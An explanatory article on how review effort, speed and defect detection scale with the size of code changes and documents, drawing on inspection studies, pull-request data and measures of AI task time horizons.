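# How Review Effort Grows with the Size of Code and Documents

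## Size, effort and detection

In code review, someone other than the author reads a program's source code to find mistakes, usually before the code goes into use. Specifications, scientific manuscripts and contracts go through similar checks, and in all of them the reviewer's work depends on how much there is to read. A reviewer with one hour has 36 seconds for each line of a 100-line change, but only 3.6 seconds for each line of a 1,000-line change. The reviewer can skim the larger change, find nine more hours, or ask the author to split it into smaller pieces, which works only if the pieces make sense separately.

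Since the 1970s, researchers have studied how much reviewers miss when they go faster, and whether ten times the code takes ten times as long to review, or longer. AI tools that write code have made these questions more pressing. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) argues that these tools speed up writing and so give people more code to check, while the checking remains largely manual.

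### Inspections, modern reviews and pull requests

An inspection is a formal review with assigned roles. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes the procedure that IBM had been using. A moderator leads a team of about four, which also includes the program's designer, coder and tester. The team first gets an overview of the work. Each member then studies it alone, and the team meets to find errors, leaving the solutions for later. Afterwards the program's author corrects the errors and the moderator checks the corrections.

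Modern code review is lighter than formal inspection. Reviewers read a proposed change in a software tool when they have time and leave comments there, without having to meet in person. A review covers only the change, while an inspection may cover a whole module. The most familiar form is the pull request, especially in open-source projects. *Interpersonal Conflicts During Code Review* (2022) describes the process: a contributor copies the project's code, alters the copy and offers the result, and an integrator accepts it or asks for more work. Between Fagan's inspection meetings and the pull request, open-source projects such as Apache reviewed patches on mailing lists, and then web tools appeared, such as Google's Mondrian in 2006 and GitHub in 2008.

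This shift changed what researchers can measure. Fagan's report form has boxes for the person-hours spent on preparation, meeting, rework and follow-up. Today's review tools log when a change arrived and when someone approved it, which doesn't show how long anyone spent reading.

### The measures

The *artifact* is the thing under review, such as a code change, specification or manuscript. Its size may mean lines changed, files touched or, for a document, pages. Even a line count depends on conventions. Fagan, for example, left out comments and counted a macro (a shorthand that expands into many instructions) only once. Changes with the same line count can also take very different amounts of work to review. A pull request that renames a function across 40 files may change 400 lines and take ten minutes to check, while 400 new lines that handle payments may take an afternoon.

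*Review effort* is the person-hours spent checking. Four people in a two-hour meeting spend eight person-hours, not counting preparation. *Review latency* is calendar time. If a change arrives on Monday morning and a reviewer opens it on Tuesday morning, reads for twenty minutes and approves it, the latency is about 24 hours and the effort is a third of a person-hour. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (Kudrjavets, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) splits latency into time to first response, time to acceptance and time until the change is merged, and calls the idle stretches "non-productive time". Other researchers use different start and end points, so two papers on "review time" may cover different intervals.

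*Review rate* is the number of lines or pages that one reviewer checks in an hour, so 300 lines in ninety minutes is a rate of 200 lines an hour. Fagan recommended rates for inspections, but converting them into effort requires multiplying the time spent by the number of reviewers. A team of four that covers 200 lines in a one-hour meeting has a rate of 200 lines an hour and an effort of four person-hours, or 50 lines per person-hour.

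The remaining measures concern defects. Fagan calls them "errors" and defines an error as any condition that causes a malfunction or prevents the expected or specified result. Many modern reviewers also comment on readability and design, so a study that counts comments may include things Fagan would have left out. The *detection rate*, which Fagan calls "error detection efficiency", is the number of errors an inspection finds divided by the number in the product beforehand. *Found-defect density* is the number of defects found per thousand lines or per page. An *escaped defect* is one that remains in the artifact after the review. The table applies these terms to the reviewer with one hour. The defect numbers are invented and assume 30 defects per thousand lines in both changes.

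| | 100-line change | 1,000-line change |
|---|---|---|
| Review effort | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Review rate (lines an hour) | 100 | 1,000 |
| Defects present | 3 | 30 |
| Defects found | 2 | 8 |
| Detection rate | 67% | 27% |
| Found-defect density (per thousand lines) | 20 | 8 |
| Escaped defects | 1 | 22 |

Reviewers find four times as many defects in Tuesday's hour as in Monday's, but the density of defects found falls from 20 to 8, and they miss 22 defects instead of one. A manager who counted only the defects found would call Tuesday's hour the better one.

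In real projects nobody knows how many defects are present, so researchers estimate the number, typically by adding the defects found later to those found in review. Fagan did this for a program of 4,439 statements at the insurer Aetna. Inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements, and unit testing and the preparation for acceptance testing found 8 more. Acceptance testing itself and six months of use found none, so he put the inspections' detection rate at 82 percent. The total leaves out any error that no test or user triggered in that time, so the true rate may have been lower.

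Defect density, the number of defects found per thousand lines, is widely reported because it needs no estimate of the total number of defects. But it depends on both how many defects were present and what share of them the reviewers caught. An example in Fagan's paper lists a module named Lima, with 106 lines and 2 errors found, and a module named Delta, with 195 lines and 3 errors found. Inspectors found more errors in Delta, but its density is lower, at 15 per thousand lines against Lima's 19. Fagan used such lists to pick out error-prone modules, and he stated that this assumes a fairly constant detection rate. If inspectors caught half the errors in both modules, Lima began with four and Delta with six, so Delta had fewer errors per line. But if both modules began with the same error density and inspectors caught half of Lima's errors, Delta began with about seven, and inspectors caught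 only about 41 percent of them.

Those two rows don't show which explanation is right. The counts are also so small that one more defect found in Delta would have raised its density to 21 per thousand lines, above Lima's. Elsewhere in the same list, modules of 128 and 323 lines have the same density, 31. The difficulty of telling the explanations apart affects every later finding that density falls with size, and the better studies try to find out how many defects were there to begin with.

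### The size exponent

A power law is a compact way to describe how effort grows:

effort = a × size^b

Here *a* is the effort for an artifact of one unit, and *b*, the size exponent, determines how fast effort grows with size. Growth is sublinear when *b* is below 1, linear at 1 and superlinear above 1. Suppose the unit is 100 lines and *a* is one hour. A 1,000-line change is ten units, so it takes 10^0.5, or about 3.2 hours, at *b* = 0.5; 10 hours at *b* = 1; and 10^1.3, or about 20 hours, at *b* = 1.3. Compared with a 100-line change, each line gets about a third of the review time at *b* = 0.5 and twice the time at *b* = 1.3.

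The exponent b is the logarithm of the effort ratio divided by the logarithm of the size ratio. If the 100-line change took one hour and the 1,000-line change took five, b is log 5 / log 10, or about 0.7. Fagan's planning table sets hours in proportion to lines, so b = 1, but the table is a scheduling rule that he did not derive from comparing large and small inspections.

The exponent b can vary with size. Suppose that a reviewer needs fifteen minutes to understand the purpose of any change and then reads 200 lines an hour. A 100-line change takes 45 minutes and a 1,000-line change takes 5 hours 15 minutes, seven times as long, so b is about 0.85. From 1,000 to 10,000 lines, b rises to 0.98 because the fixed fifteen minutes becomes a smaller share of the total. An exponent fitted to small pull requests is therefore a poor guide to very large ones.

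The exponent also determines whether splitting a change saves review time. At b = 1.3, reviewing ten separate 100-line changes takes 10 hours, compared with 20 for a single 1,000-line change. At b = 0.5, the ten changes still take 10 hours, but the single change takes only 3.2. This comparison assumes that a reviewer of the pieces can find everything that a reviewer of the whole could find. That assumption fails for a *delocalised defect*, which a reader can see only by relating code or text in several places.

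### Three questions about cost

"Review effort" in the formula can mean any of three quantities, and much confusion comes from mistaking an answer about one for an answer about another.

How much time reviewers spend as size grows is a question about behaviour, which researchers can answer by watching reviewers or logging their time. In the table above, the reviewer spends one hour on either change, so b is 0.

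The invented reviewer's b of 0 doesn't show how much time reviewers would need to keep quality constant, because detection fell from 67 percent to 27 and the reviewer never spent the time needed to keep it at 67. Finding that time requires an experiment that varies review time, or a model of how detection depends on it. Constant quality here means a constant detection rate. At 67 percent, reviewers miss ten defects in the large change and one in the small one. A team that accepts only one escaped defect at any size has to catch 29 of the 30 in the large change, a much stricter standard that would raise b.

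The review time for an accepted result, meaning an output that passes review and goes into use, includes the time spent reviewing failed attempts. If reviewing an attempt takes R hours and a share p of attempts passes, each accepted result takes an average of R / p hours of review, provided that attempts are independent and reviewers read failures as carefully as successes. Suppose a small task takes one hour to review and passes half the time. Each accepted result then takes two hours of review. If a task ten times the size takes ten hours to review and passes a quarter of the time, each accepted result takes forty hours. Review time per attempt grows linearly in this example, but review time per accepted result grows twentyfold for a tenfold increase in size, as if the exponent b were 1.3. The growth beyond tenfold comes entirely from the larger share of failed attempts.

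The total cost includes production, corrections and escaped defects as well as the review itself. Fagan estimated that rework is 10 to 100 times cheaper when done close to an error's origin than in the last half of the process. A hurried review can therefore seem to save money at first but cost more overall.

### AI tasks measured in hours

The best-known measure of what AI systems can do on long tasks is the *50 percent time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled human needs. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed professionals on a set of tasks, gave the same tasks to AI systems, fitted a curve of success rate against human time, and found the point where the curve crosses 50 percent. The tasks ranged from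 one second to around 30 hours of human time. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script, one of about an hour is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, and an eight-hour one is to make a trading simulation run thirty times faster.

The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an AI system can work alone. AI systems typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 50 percent success rate is an average, and the chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours and always failed on another third. This weakens the R / p formula, because retrying doesn't help with a task that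 the system always fails.

A program scored those tasks automatically, so nobody had to check the output and the horizon does not account for review. In a note published by METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors warns that a horizon of X hours does not make tasks under X hours safe to delegate. Some very important tasks that are hard to verify are worth automating only at a success rate of 98 percent or more. The author adds that a system that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, with each intervention taking more human labour, and that estimating a speed-up from horizons requires measuring, among other things, the time people spend checking output.

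Human hours also don't translate directly into lines of code. Eight hours of debugging can end in a one-line fix, and a reviewer of that fix may have to retrace much of the search. Hours are also an uneven scale of difficulty for machines. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Splitting long tasks also helps less. METR defines a long task as one that people cannot trivially cut into independent parts, so it does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task.

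Automatic scoring is starting to fall short as the tasks used to test AI models become longer and more open-ended. METR considered its earlier task suite unreliable above 16 hours, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that a November 2026 update added far longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, AI models had to design new evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs by hand and judged none of them useful.

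OpenAI's figures for its own research work also suggest that larger tasks need more review. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October 2026 agents finished, without human help, 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of tasks that would take four to eight. If all other attempts failed and the only remedy were to retry independently, each accepted result would need about 2.2 reviews for the shorter tasks and 2.9 for the longer ones, and each review of a longer task would cover more work. Teams need less review than this when they can repair a nearly correct result, and more when failures are hard to spot. OpenAI notes that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take substantial human correction.

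## Review speed and session length

The oldest quantitative claim about review is that reviewers miss defects when they read above a certain speed. If that speed is a fixed number of lines per hour, review time at constant quality is proportional to size, so the size exponent is 1. The claim began as scheduling advice, and most of the data came later.

### Recommended speeds

In Fagan's planning table for systems programming at IBM, each inspector prepares at 125 lines of code an hour, and the team then covers 150 lines an hour in the meeting. The rates for designs are a little lower, at 100 and 130. At the code rates, a team of four spends about 59 person-hours preparing and meeting to inspect 1,000 lines. Fagan called the numbers conservative and meant them as a starting point until a project had its own history. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a paper on spreadsheet errors, traces his inspection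 principles to his own experience running inspections.

Fagan's own paper contains a counterexample. The Aetna inspectors who caught 82 percent of the errors covered 709 statements an hour in preparation and 539 an hour in the inspection meeting, which he described as four to six times faster than systems programming. It may therefore be fine to review an insurance application at a speed that would be too fast for an operating system.

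Later guidance was firmer and rested on more data. *A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction* (1988), from Bell Labs, used data from several hundred code inspections and later testing to relate inspection effort per thousand lines to effectiveness, and engineers used the model to set recommended speeds. Baum and Schneider, in *On the Need for a New Generation of Code Review Tools*, cite the textbook *Software Inspection* (Gilb and Graham, 1993) for the claim that effectiveness drops greatly outside an optimal range of speeds. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) gives an optimal range for documents of 1 ± 0.8 pages an hour, with 300 words to the page, or 60 to 540 words an hour. A 30-page specification would take one reader 30 hours at the midpoint and about 17 at the fast end.

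Many reviewers work faster than guidelines recommend. In an industrial trial described in *Inspection and Test Process Integration Based on Explicit Test Prioritization Strategies* (2013), inspectors covered about 630 lines an hour, after 550 and 685 in two earlier runs. This rate is high compared with the literature but consistent with industry experience, according to the paper. The gap arises partly because the 630 lines included blank lines and comments, and partly because checklists directed inspectors to certain parts of the code and let them read the rest faster.

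### What happens at higher speeds

*Experience with Inspection in Ultralarge-Scale Developments* (Russell, 1991) reports the largest early data set, from a 1988 study of inspections covering 2.5 million lines at Bell-Northern Research, a telecommunications laboratory. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) gives the study's error rates by speed, along with those from an analysis by Basili and Perricone. The last column of the table multiplies speed by density.

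| Study | Lines an hour | Errors found per thousand lines | Errors found per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basili and Perricone | 50 | 16 | 0.8 |
| Basili and Perricone | 150 | 12 | 1.8 |
| Basili and Perricone | 200 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Russell | 150 | 37 | 5.6 |
| Russell | 450 | 15 | 6.8 |
| Russell | 750 | 8 | 6.0 |

In Russell's data, the number of errors found per line fell by 78 percent as inspection speed rose fivefold, but teams found about six errors per hour at every speed. A team would find about 28 errors in 750 lines if it spent five hours on them, and about six if it spent one hour. Over this range, teams found about as many errors in each extra hour as in the one before, so the data show no point at which slowing down further stopped helping.

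These are densities, so they don't show what share of the errors the inspectors caught. Speed and density are also both calculated from the number of lines, so density can fall as speed rises even when the reviewer misses no more errors. Suppose a reviewer spends an hour on 150 lines of complicated logic and finds five errors. If the same change also has 150 lines of error-free constant definitions that take five minutes to review, the reviewer's speed rises from 150 to 277 lines an hour and the density falls from 33 to 17 errors per thousand lines.

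Speed also matters less when more people read. Panko reproduces figures from Weller, who analysed more than 6,000 inspections. Teams of three that prepared at under 200 lines an hour found errors in 2.4 percent of lines, and faster teams of three found them in 1.2 percent. Teams of four found errors in 3.1 percent of lines at the slower speed and 2.5 percent at the faster. Faster preparation therefore went with a yield about half as high in teams of three, but only about a fifth lower in teams of four. A manager who cannot get reviewers to slow down might do nearly as well by adding a reader, though that would take a third more person-hours.

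*The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) reports that, at one company, developers who checked their own code at over 700 lines an hour found 14 percent of the defects, while peer inspections at a little over 200 lines an hour found 68 percent. The slower reviews were also done by other people, so speed may not explain the whole difference.

The relationship between review speed and defects found can be unstable. Shull and Seaman (2008), in *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, collected 2,529 inspections from 81 NASA projects and compared those that kept to the agency's recommended page rate with those that did not. Before 1995, the compliant inspections averaged 15.6 defects and the others 7.4. From 1995 on, the averages were 4.4 and 4.1, a difference that chance could easily explain, though only 23 of the later inspections had complied.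 In the combined data, inspections at the recommended rate found more defects per page but fewer per person-hour.

### The Personal Software Process study

The most careful attempt to isolate the effect of review speed uses records from the Personal Software Process, a course in which programmers write ten programs and log their time and defects. From the seventh program on, they review their own design and then their code before compiling it. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed two sets of 371 and 246 programs from the course. *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality* (Paulk, 2005), a dissertation on the same kind of records, describes the method more fully.

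The programmers also logged the defects that compiling and testing found later, so Paulk could calculate each review's detection rate, the share of defects it caught. He left out reviews with no defects to find. He regressed this rate on review time per thousand lines, controlling for the size of the program, the time spent designing or coding it, and the programmer's ability. He measured ability as the average density of defects that reached testing in the programmer's first three programs, written before the course introduced reviews.

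Each extra hour of review per thousand lines was associated with a detection rate 2 to 4 percentage points higher for code, depending on the data set, and 2 to 3 points higher for designs. Slowing a code review from 400 lines an hour to 200 adds two and a half hours per thousand lines, which corresponds to a detection rate 5 to 10 points higher. Program size had no significant effect once the model included review speed. Paulk also divided the reviews at 200 lines an hour, the usual recommendation. The table gives the average detection rates with outliers removed.

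| | Faster than 200 lines an hour | Recommended speed |
|---|---|---|
| Design reviews, programs in C | 48% | 67% |
| Design reviews, programs in C++ | 50% | 60% |
| Code reviews, programs in C | 42% | 53% |
| Code reviews, programs in C++ | 44% | 55% |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one for C++ designs. Kemerer and Paulk used both regression and mixed models, which avoid treating several programs by the same person as independent evidence. They recommend reviewing at most 200 lines an hour. At that speed or slower, reviews caught nearly two thirds of the design defects and over half of the code defects. Later data from the course show similar results. According to *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), design reviews caught 53 percent of the defects that programmers introduced during design.

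The figure of 200 deserves less weight than people usually give it. Paulk tested it because it was already the recommended limit, and his plots of detection against speed showed no point at which performance clearly changed. He thought each programmer might do better to find a personal speed by measurement. Speed and the other three variables together explained only 2 to 5 percent of the variation in design reviews and 8 to 10 percent in code reviews. Many reviews caught everything or nothing, which is likely when a program has only one or two defects. A slower pace therefore raises average detection over hundreds of reviews but is little help in predicting the result of a single review.

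These programmers were also checking their own classroom exercises. Paulk had two smaller sets of industry data, which gave different results. In a project with five programmers and 15 modules, slower work was associated with higher defect detection in individual design and code reviews and in team design inspections, but the association was not significant in team code inspections. The other set covered 162 code inspections from a long-running maintenance project on a high-reliability system. Inspections faster than the limit of 250 lines an hour caught 72 percent of the defects, and those within it caught 61 percent. This is the opposite of the expected pattern, but the difference could be due to chance.

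Paulk suggested that the maintenance project had so many quality controls that other controls made up for a weak inspection. That would explain why almost no defects reached its users, but not the detection rates, because a defect that a later control catches still counts as one the inspection missed.

### Does going slower cause reviewers to find more?

In all of these studies, reviewers or their teams chose the pace and the researchers recorded it afterwards, so slower reviewers may find more defects because they are better reviewers. Paulk's control for ability deals with part of this, but it measures how few defects people leave in their own programs, and finding defects by reading may be a separate skill. He also found that years of experience, degrees and the number of programming languages a person knew did not predict quality, so a study that controls for seniority has probably not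 controlled for skill. Baum and Schneider cite an experiment by Porter and colleagues in which reviewers, authors and the code itself accounted for much more of the variation in defects found than the way the team organised the inspection. The bias could also be in the opposite direction. If experts read quickly and still find many defects, a raw comparison of fast and slow reviews understates how many more defects an ordinary reader misses by reading faster.

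Reviewers may also slow down because they are finding defects. Suppose a reviewer reads 300 lines an hour and needs five minutes to write up each defect. On a 300-line change with twelve defects, a reviewer who finds two takes 70 minutes and averages 257 lines an hour, while one who finds all twelve takes two hours and averages 150. Both read at the same pace, but the slower recorded speed is paired with a detection rate of 100 percent and the faster one with 17 percent. Neither controlling for programmer ability and program size nor using a mixed model removes this effect.

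The type of material under review can also produce the link between slow reading and finding more defects. *An analysis of defect densities found during software inspections* covers 203 inspections at JPL, the NASA laboratory, where requirements documents had significantly more defects per page than later work products. If people also read requirements more slowly than code, pooling the two makes slow reading appear to find more defects. Rigby and co-authors found similar confounding in modern review. Changes without any review discussion tended to touch files with many earlier defects, and those were the files that had more defects after release.

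An experiment could settle the matter by giving reviewers the same code, with known defects, and assigning their speed at random. Without one, the safest reading is that slower review finds more defects, since the effect remains after Paulk's controls, but that the size of the effect is uncertain. Detection also seems to fall gradually as speed rises, which makes 200 lines an hour a convention rather than a sharp threshold.

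### How long a session can last

Fagan observed that most teams' error detection declines after two hours and picks up again after a different activity. He advised sessions of no more than two hours, with at most two a day, but gave no supporting data.

The tighter limit of 60 to 90 minutes appears mainly in summaries of a study of reviews at Cisco by SmartBear, a company that sells review tools. According to a repost on the snippet-sharing site Cacher, detection rates "plummet after 90 minutes". On his blog, Conley interpreted the study as showing that reviewers find defects at a steady rate for about an hour, after which the rate drops. He doubted that the rate is steady, because it should depend on the code and the reviewer's experience.

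In NASA's inspection records, by contrast, Shull and Seaman found that the 36 inspections with meetings of more than two hours averaged 23.6 defects, against 7.1 for the 644 with shorter meetings. They had already corrected records in which some NASA centers had entered person-hours as meeting length, and dropped meetings of over four hours. Some of the remaining long meetings may still have been several short ones added together.

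Even without that problem, the totals could not show whether attention fades, because a team with more defects to discuss needs a longer meeting. Teams in long meetings did find fewer defects per person-hour, as they would if they were tired, but a slow pace would also lower that rate. A proper test would compare the second hour of a session with the first, on material of similar difficulty.

Baum and Schneider cite *Factors affecting design inspection effectiveness in software development* (Raz and Yaung, 1997) and a study of reviews at Lucent as evidence that concentration fades during a review. Psychologists have also shown in the laboratory that people who watch a display for rare signals miss more of them as time passes, often within the first half hour. Code reviewers, though, are following an argument, set their own pace and can reread, so the laboratory result supports taking breaks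 but doesn't show when to take them. Some limit on session length is plausible, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as 60 or 90 minutes.

### Ten hours for 2,000 lines

At 200 lines an hour, a 2,000-line change takes one reviewer ten hours. A 90-minute session covers 300 lines, so the work takes seven sessions, the last an hour long. At two sessions a day, the review takes three and a half days. A team of four working at Fagan's speeds would need about 117 person-hours.

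If reviewers keep to the speed limit, review time grows in proportion to size, but whether review quality stays constant has to be measured. Paulk found that size made no significant difference once speed was in the model, which suggests that quality does hold as size grows. However, his classroom programs were exercises, and in the 15-module project only two modules had more than 800 lines, and their meetings stayed within two hours. This evidence doesn't cover reviews that run to seven sessions.

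A reviewer who comes back the next morning has to relearn the change. If that takes 15 minutes at the start of every session after the first, a 2,000-line change takes 11 hours 45 minutes instead of ten hours, and a 1,000-line change takes 5 hours 45 minutes instead of five hours. Review time per line rises by less than a fifth, and total time still grows almost linearly with the size of the change.

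Review time grows faster than size if relearning time increases with the amount already read. Suppose a reviewer starts each session by spending five minutes relearning the material from each earlier session. The 1,000-line change then takes five and a half hours and the 2,000-line change takes 13, which gives a size exponent of about 1.24. In the nineteenth session the reviewer would spend all 90 minutes relearning, and so would never get past line 2,850. The five-minute figure is invented, and notes or a good summary would reduce it. But the exponent depends on how relearning time grows, which none of these studies measured.

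Splitting a review into sessions also separates lines that a reader needs to see together. If a delocalised defect involves two lines placed at random, they fall in different sessions about 85 percent of the time in the 2,000-line change and 50 percent of the time in a 600-line change read in two sessions. Real pairs are probably closer together than that, and reviewers remember some of what they read the day before. Baum and Schneider would leave changes at their "smallest natural size" instead of cutting every one down, partly because a change should be self-contained. A reviewer who keeps strictly to 200 lines an hour has no time set aside for going back to compare code from different sessions.

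## Time spent on larger changes

Working reviewers rarely keep to a fixed speed, and the records of what they do show time growing much more slowly than size.

### Preparation time at Lucent

*Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting* (Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues, 1999) gives the most direct record of review effort. It analyses reviews at a Lucent development centre for optical networking in Nuremberg, where reviews took up 12 to 18 percent of all development effort. Of the 340 reviews, 145 covered specifications, 94 designs and 101 code. They worked much like Fagan's inspections, most often with three reviewers. For each review, a team member recorded in a database the artifact's size, the number of defects, and the person-hours spent on preparation and meetings, which were self-reported.

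Reviewers can find more defects in a larger artifact both because it contains more of them and because they may spend more time looking. Path analysis separates these two effects. The analyst draws arrows from size to preparation effort, from preparation effort to defects found, and directly from size to defects found. One regression predicts effort from size, and a second predicts defects found from size and effort together. These regressions give each arrow a coefficient, and multiplying the coefficients along a route gives that route's effect. For specifications, the effect through effort is 0.17 × 0.77, or 0.13. Adding the direct effect of 0.11 gives a total of 0.24.

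Laitenberger and colleagues expected diminishing returns everywhere, so they first took logarithms of all three quantities. This turns effort = a × size^b into a straight line with slope b.

| | Specifications | Designs | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median size | 24 pages | 22.5 pages | 1,450 lines |
| Median review effort (person-hours) | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Median defects found | 12 | 15 | 14 |
| Size to preparation effort | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.287 |
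| Preparation effort to defects found | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Size to defects found, direct | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Size to defects found, total | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.29 |

All the coefficients on single arrows are statistically significant except the 0.13 for code. In every column, effort predicts the number of defects found better than size does. As with review speed, some of the causation may run the other way, from defects found to effort, but the model has no arrow for that.

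Size accounts for 3 percent of the variation in preparation effort for specifications, 24 percent for designs and 8 percent for code, based on the squared coefficients in the row from size to preparation effort. A manager could therefore infer almost nothing from a specification's length about how many hours reviewers had spent on it. Preparation effort is the total for all reviewers, and Laitenberger and colleagues expected longer documents to attract more of them. Where they did, the time each reviewer spent grew more slowly than the total.

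It is tempting to read 0.287 as the size exponent for code, but it is a standardised coefficient. It means that when the logarithm of size is one standard deviation higher, the logarithm of effort is on average 0.287 of *its* standard deviation higher. To get b, one has to multiply by the ratio of the two spreads:

b = coefficient × (standard deviation of log effort / standard deviation of log size)

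If effort varied exactly as widely as size, b for code would be 0.287. For b to reach 1, effort would have to vary 3.5 times as widely as size.

Laitenberger and colleagues did not publish the exponents, but their figures allow a rough guess. Preparation usually took between 2 and 8 hours, and most code components had fewer than 3,420 lines, with a median of 1,450. If 2 hours, 8 hours and 3,420 lines are quartiles, and both effort and size are roughly log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve), then log effort varies about 0.8 times as much as log size, and the exponent b for code is about 0.23. The same arithmetic gives about 0.16 for specifications and 0.43 for designs. At 0.23, a component ten times as large gets 1.7 times the preparation, so each line gets about a sixth of the time. The guess could easily be off by a third, but b would have to be about four times as large for effort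 to have kept pace with size.

Reviewers of a typical component were already reading fast. If three people split the median of 8 person-hours equally, each had 2 hours 40 minutes to read 1,450 lines and attend any meeting. Even without a meeting, each would have had to read about 540 lines an hour, well over twice the usually recommended rate.

### Why effort levelled off

Laitenberger and colleagues also report that effort rose with size up to a point and then levelled off. They considered whether the organisation had capped the number of reviewers or the reviewers had got tired. They ruled out a cap from their knowledge of how the centre worked, and concluded that fatigue was the cause.

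The data only weakly support a plateau caused by reviewer exhaustion. The logarithmic form was chosen because a ceiling was expected, but a power law with an exponent below 1 flattens without ever becoming level, so the fitted curve cannot show where a plateau begins. No size is given for the plateau either. The hours also seem rather short for exhaustion. Split among three reviewers, 2 to 8 hours of preparation is 40 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes each, and only the upper end exceeds Fagan's two-hour limit. A tired reviewer could also have continued the next day.

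A fixed time budget also explains this pattern. A reviewer who has only Wednesday afternoon free before a Thursday meeting will spend that afternoon on the document, whether it has 20 pages or 60. Laitenberger and colleagues mention deadlines as one reason to expect that more preparation would stop revealing more defects, but they don't return to deadlines when they explain the plateau. The cause matters to anyone who wants longer reviews, because breaks would help tired reviewers, while busy ones need more hours.

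The relationship may look flat partly because of how the database recorded size. The centre reviewed both new and significantly changed artifacts, and Laitenberger and colleagues suspect that the two behave differently. If a team revised five pages of a 60-page specification and the database listed all 60, reviewers who had read all five revised pages would seem to have rushed. Including such reviews would lower the coefficient. This could be why specifications, which people tend to keep revising, have the lowest coefficient, though the data don't separate new documents from revised ones.

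### Change size and time to merge

Studies of modern review have far more data but a worse measure of time spent. In *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?*, Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi (2022) collected 826,259 merged pull requests from 100 popular GitHub projects in ten programming languages. They compared the number of changed lines with the time from opening to merging, using the Spearman correlation. This ranks the pull requests by size and by time, and is 1 if the two orders agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.26 overall, and ranged from 0.20 for TypeScript to 0.37 for Python. It hardly changed with the day of the week or between company-owned projects and others.

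A repeat of the analysis covered 401,790 reviews from eight projects that use Gerrit or Phabricator, two review tools that also record when a reviewer accepted the change. The correlation between size and time to acceptance ranged from 0.11 for LibreOffice to 0.32 for LLVM, and the correlation between size and time to merge was nearly the same.

They conclude that size and time to merge are unrelated and that small changes do not merge faster, which is too strong for a correlation of 0.26 in a sample of this size. A rank correlation measures how consistently time rises with size, and it can be low even when the average rise is large. The published percentiles show roughly how large the rise is.

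| | Median | 75th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 22 | 101 | 381 |
| Hours to merge | 18 | 82 | 318 |

For both size and time to merge, the 75th percentile is about 4.6 times the median, and the 90th is about 17 or 18 times. The two are therefore spread almost equally on a logarithmic scale, and if both are roughly log-normal, the exponent for time to merge is close to their correlation, about 0.27. A pull request ten times as large would then take a little under twice as long to merge. An author who splits a change into ten equal pieces could expect each to merge in a little over half the time, but would have ten pull requests to get through review.

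Earlier studies disagree with one another, partly because they time different things. Kudrjavets and colleagues describe several:

- In FLAC and OpenAFS, two open-source projects, small patches had a better chance of acceptance, but the researchers could not establish that size affected how long acceptance took.
- In the Linux kernel, patch size was linked to the time reviewers took but not to the time until the patch was integrated.
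- Two GitHub studies concluded that shorter pull requests get faster reviews, but what they had timed was the whole interval from opening to closing.
- In 1,475 pull requests to a Shopify project, size had a statistically significant effect on review time.

The literature survey *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) nonetheless reports that smaller changes "consistently" get a faster turnaround. Most of these studies do find this, but "consistently" is misleading because the effect is small and uneven.

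### An experiment with correlations near zero

The weakest correlations come from TATA 1mg, an Indian healthcare company that built an AI review assistant. In *DeputyDev* (2025), Khare, Saini and colleagues assigned pull requests to three groups for a month in 2024, one with the assistant and two without. The correlation between lines changed and review time was 0.095 in the group with the assistant and 0.004 and 0.052 in the other two. Taken literally, these figures mean that the size of a change made almost no difference to its review time.

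Two features of the experiment push these correlations towards zero. First, Khare and colleagues removed the largest 25 percent and the smallest 10 percent of the pull requests before the analysis. Cutting off the ends of a range shrinks a correlation, and this cut removed the changes for which size would matter most. Second, the review times are extremely uneven, with a median of about 46 minutes in the two groups without the assistant but averages of 240 and 278 hours. A few pull requests that sat for weeks or months therefore dominate the averages, and they can hide the relationship between size and time in a correlation computed on raw hours.

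Khare and colleagues also give review hours per line by size. In one of the groups without the assistant, the figure falls from 21 hours per line for pull requests of up to 50 lines to 0.6 for those of 201 to 500, and in the other from 20 to 1.3. These hours include waiting time, so a one-line fix that waits ten days counts as 240 hours per line, and a 300-line change that waits just as long counts as 0.8. Dividing by size makes the ratio fall even when time is unrelated to size, so the drop does not prove that reviewers skim large changes. Laitenberger and colleagues raise a similar objection to an earlier analysis of code inspections, which had the size variable on both sides of the equation.

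Khare and colleagues attribute the pattern to fixed time, such as the time a reviewer needs to switch from other work. In their invented example, a 10-line change takes 10 minutes to review and a 100-line change takes 50, which makes *b* about 0.7. With the assistant, the times drop to 5 and 45 minutes, but *b* rises to 0.95 because the tool mostly reduced the fixed time. A change in *b* therefore doesn't show whether reviews have become more efficient unless one also knows how *a* changed.

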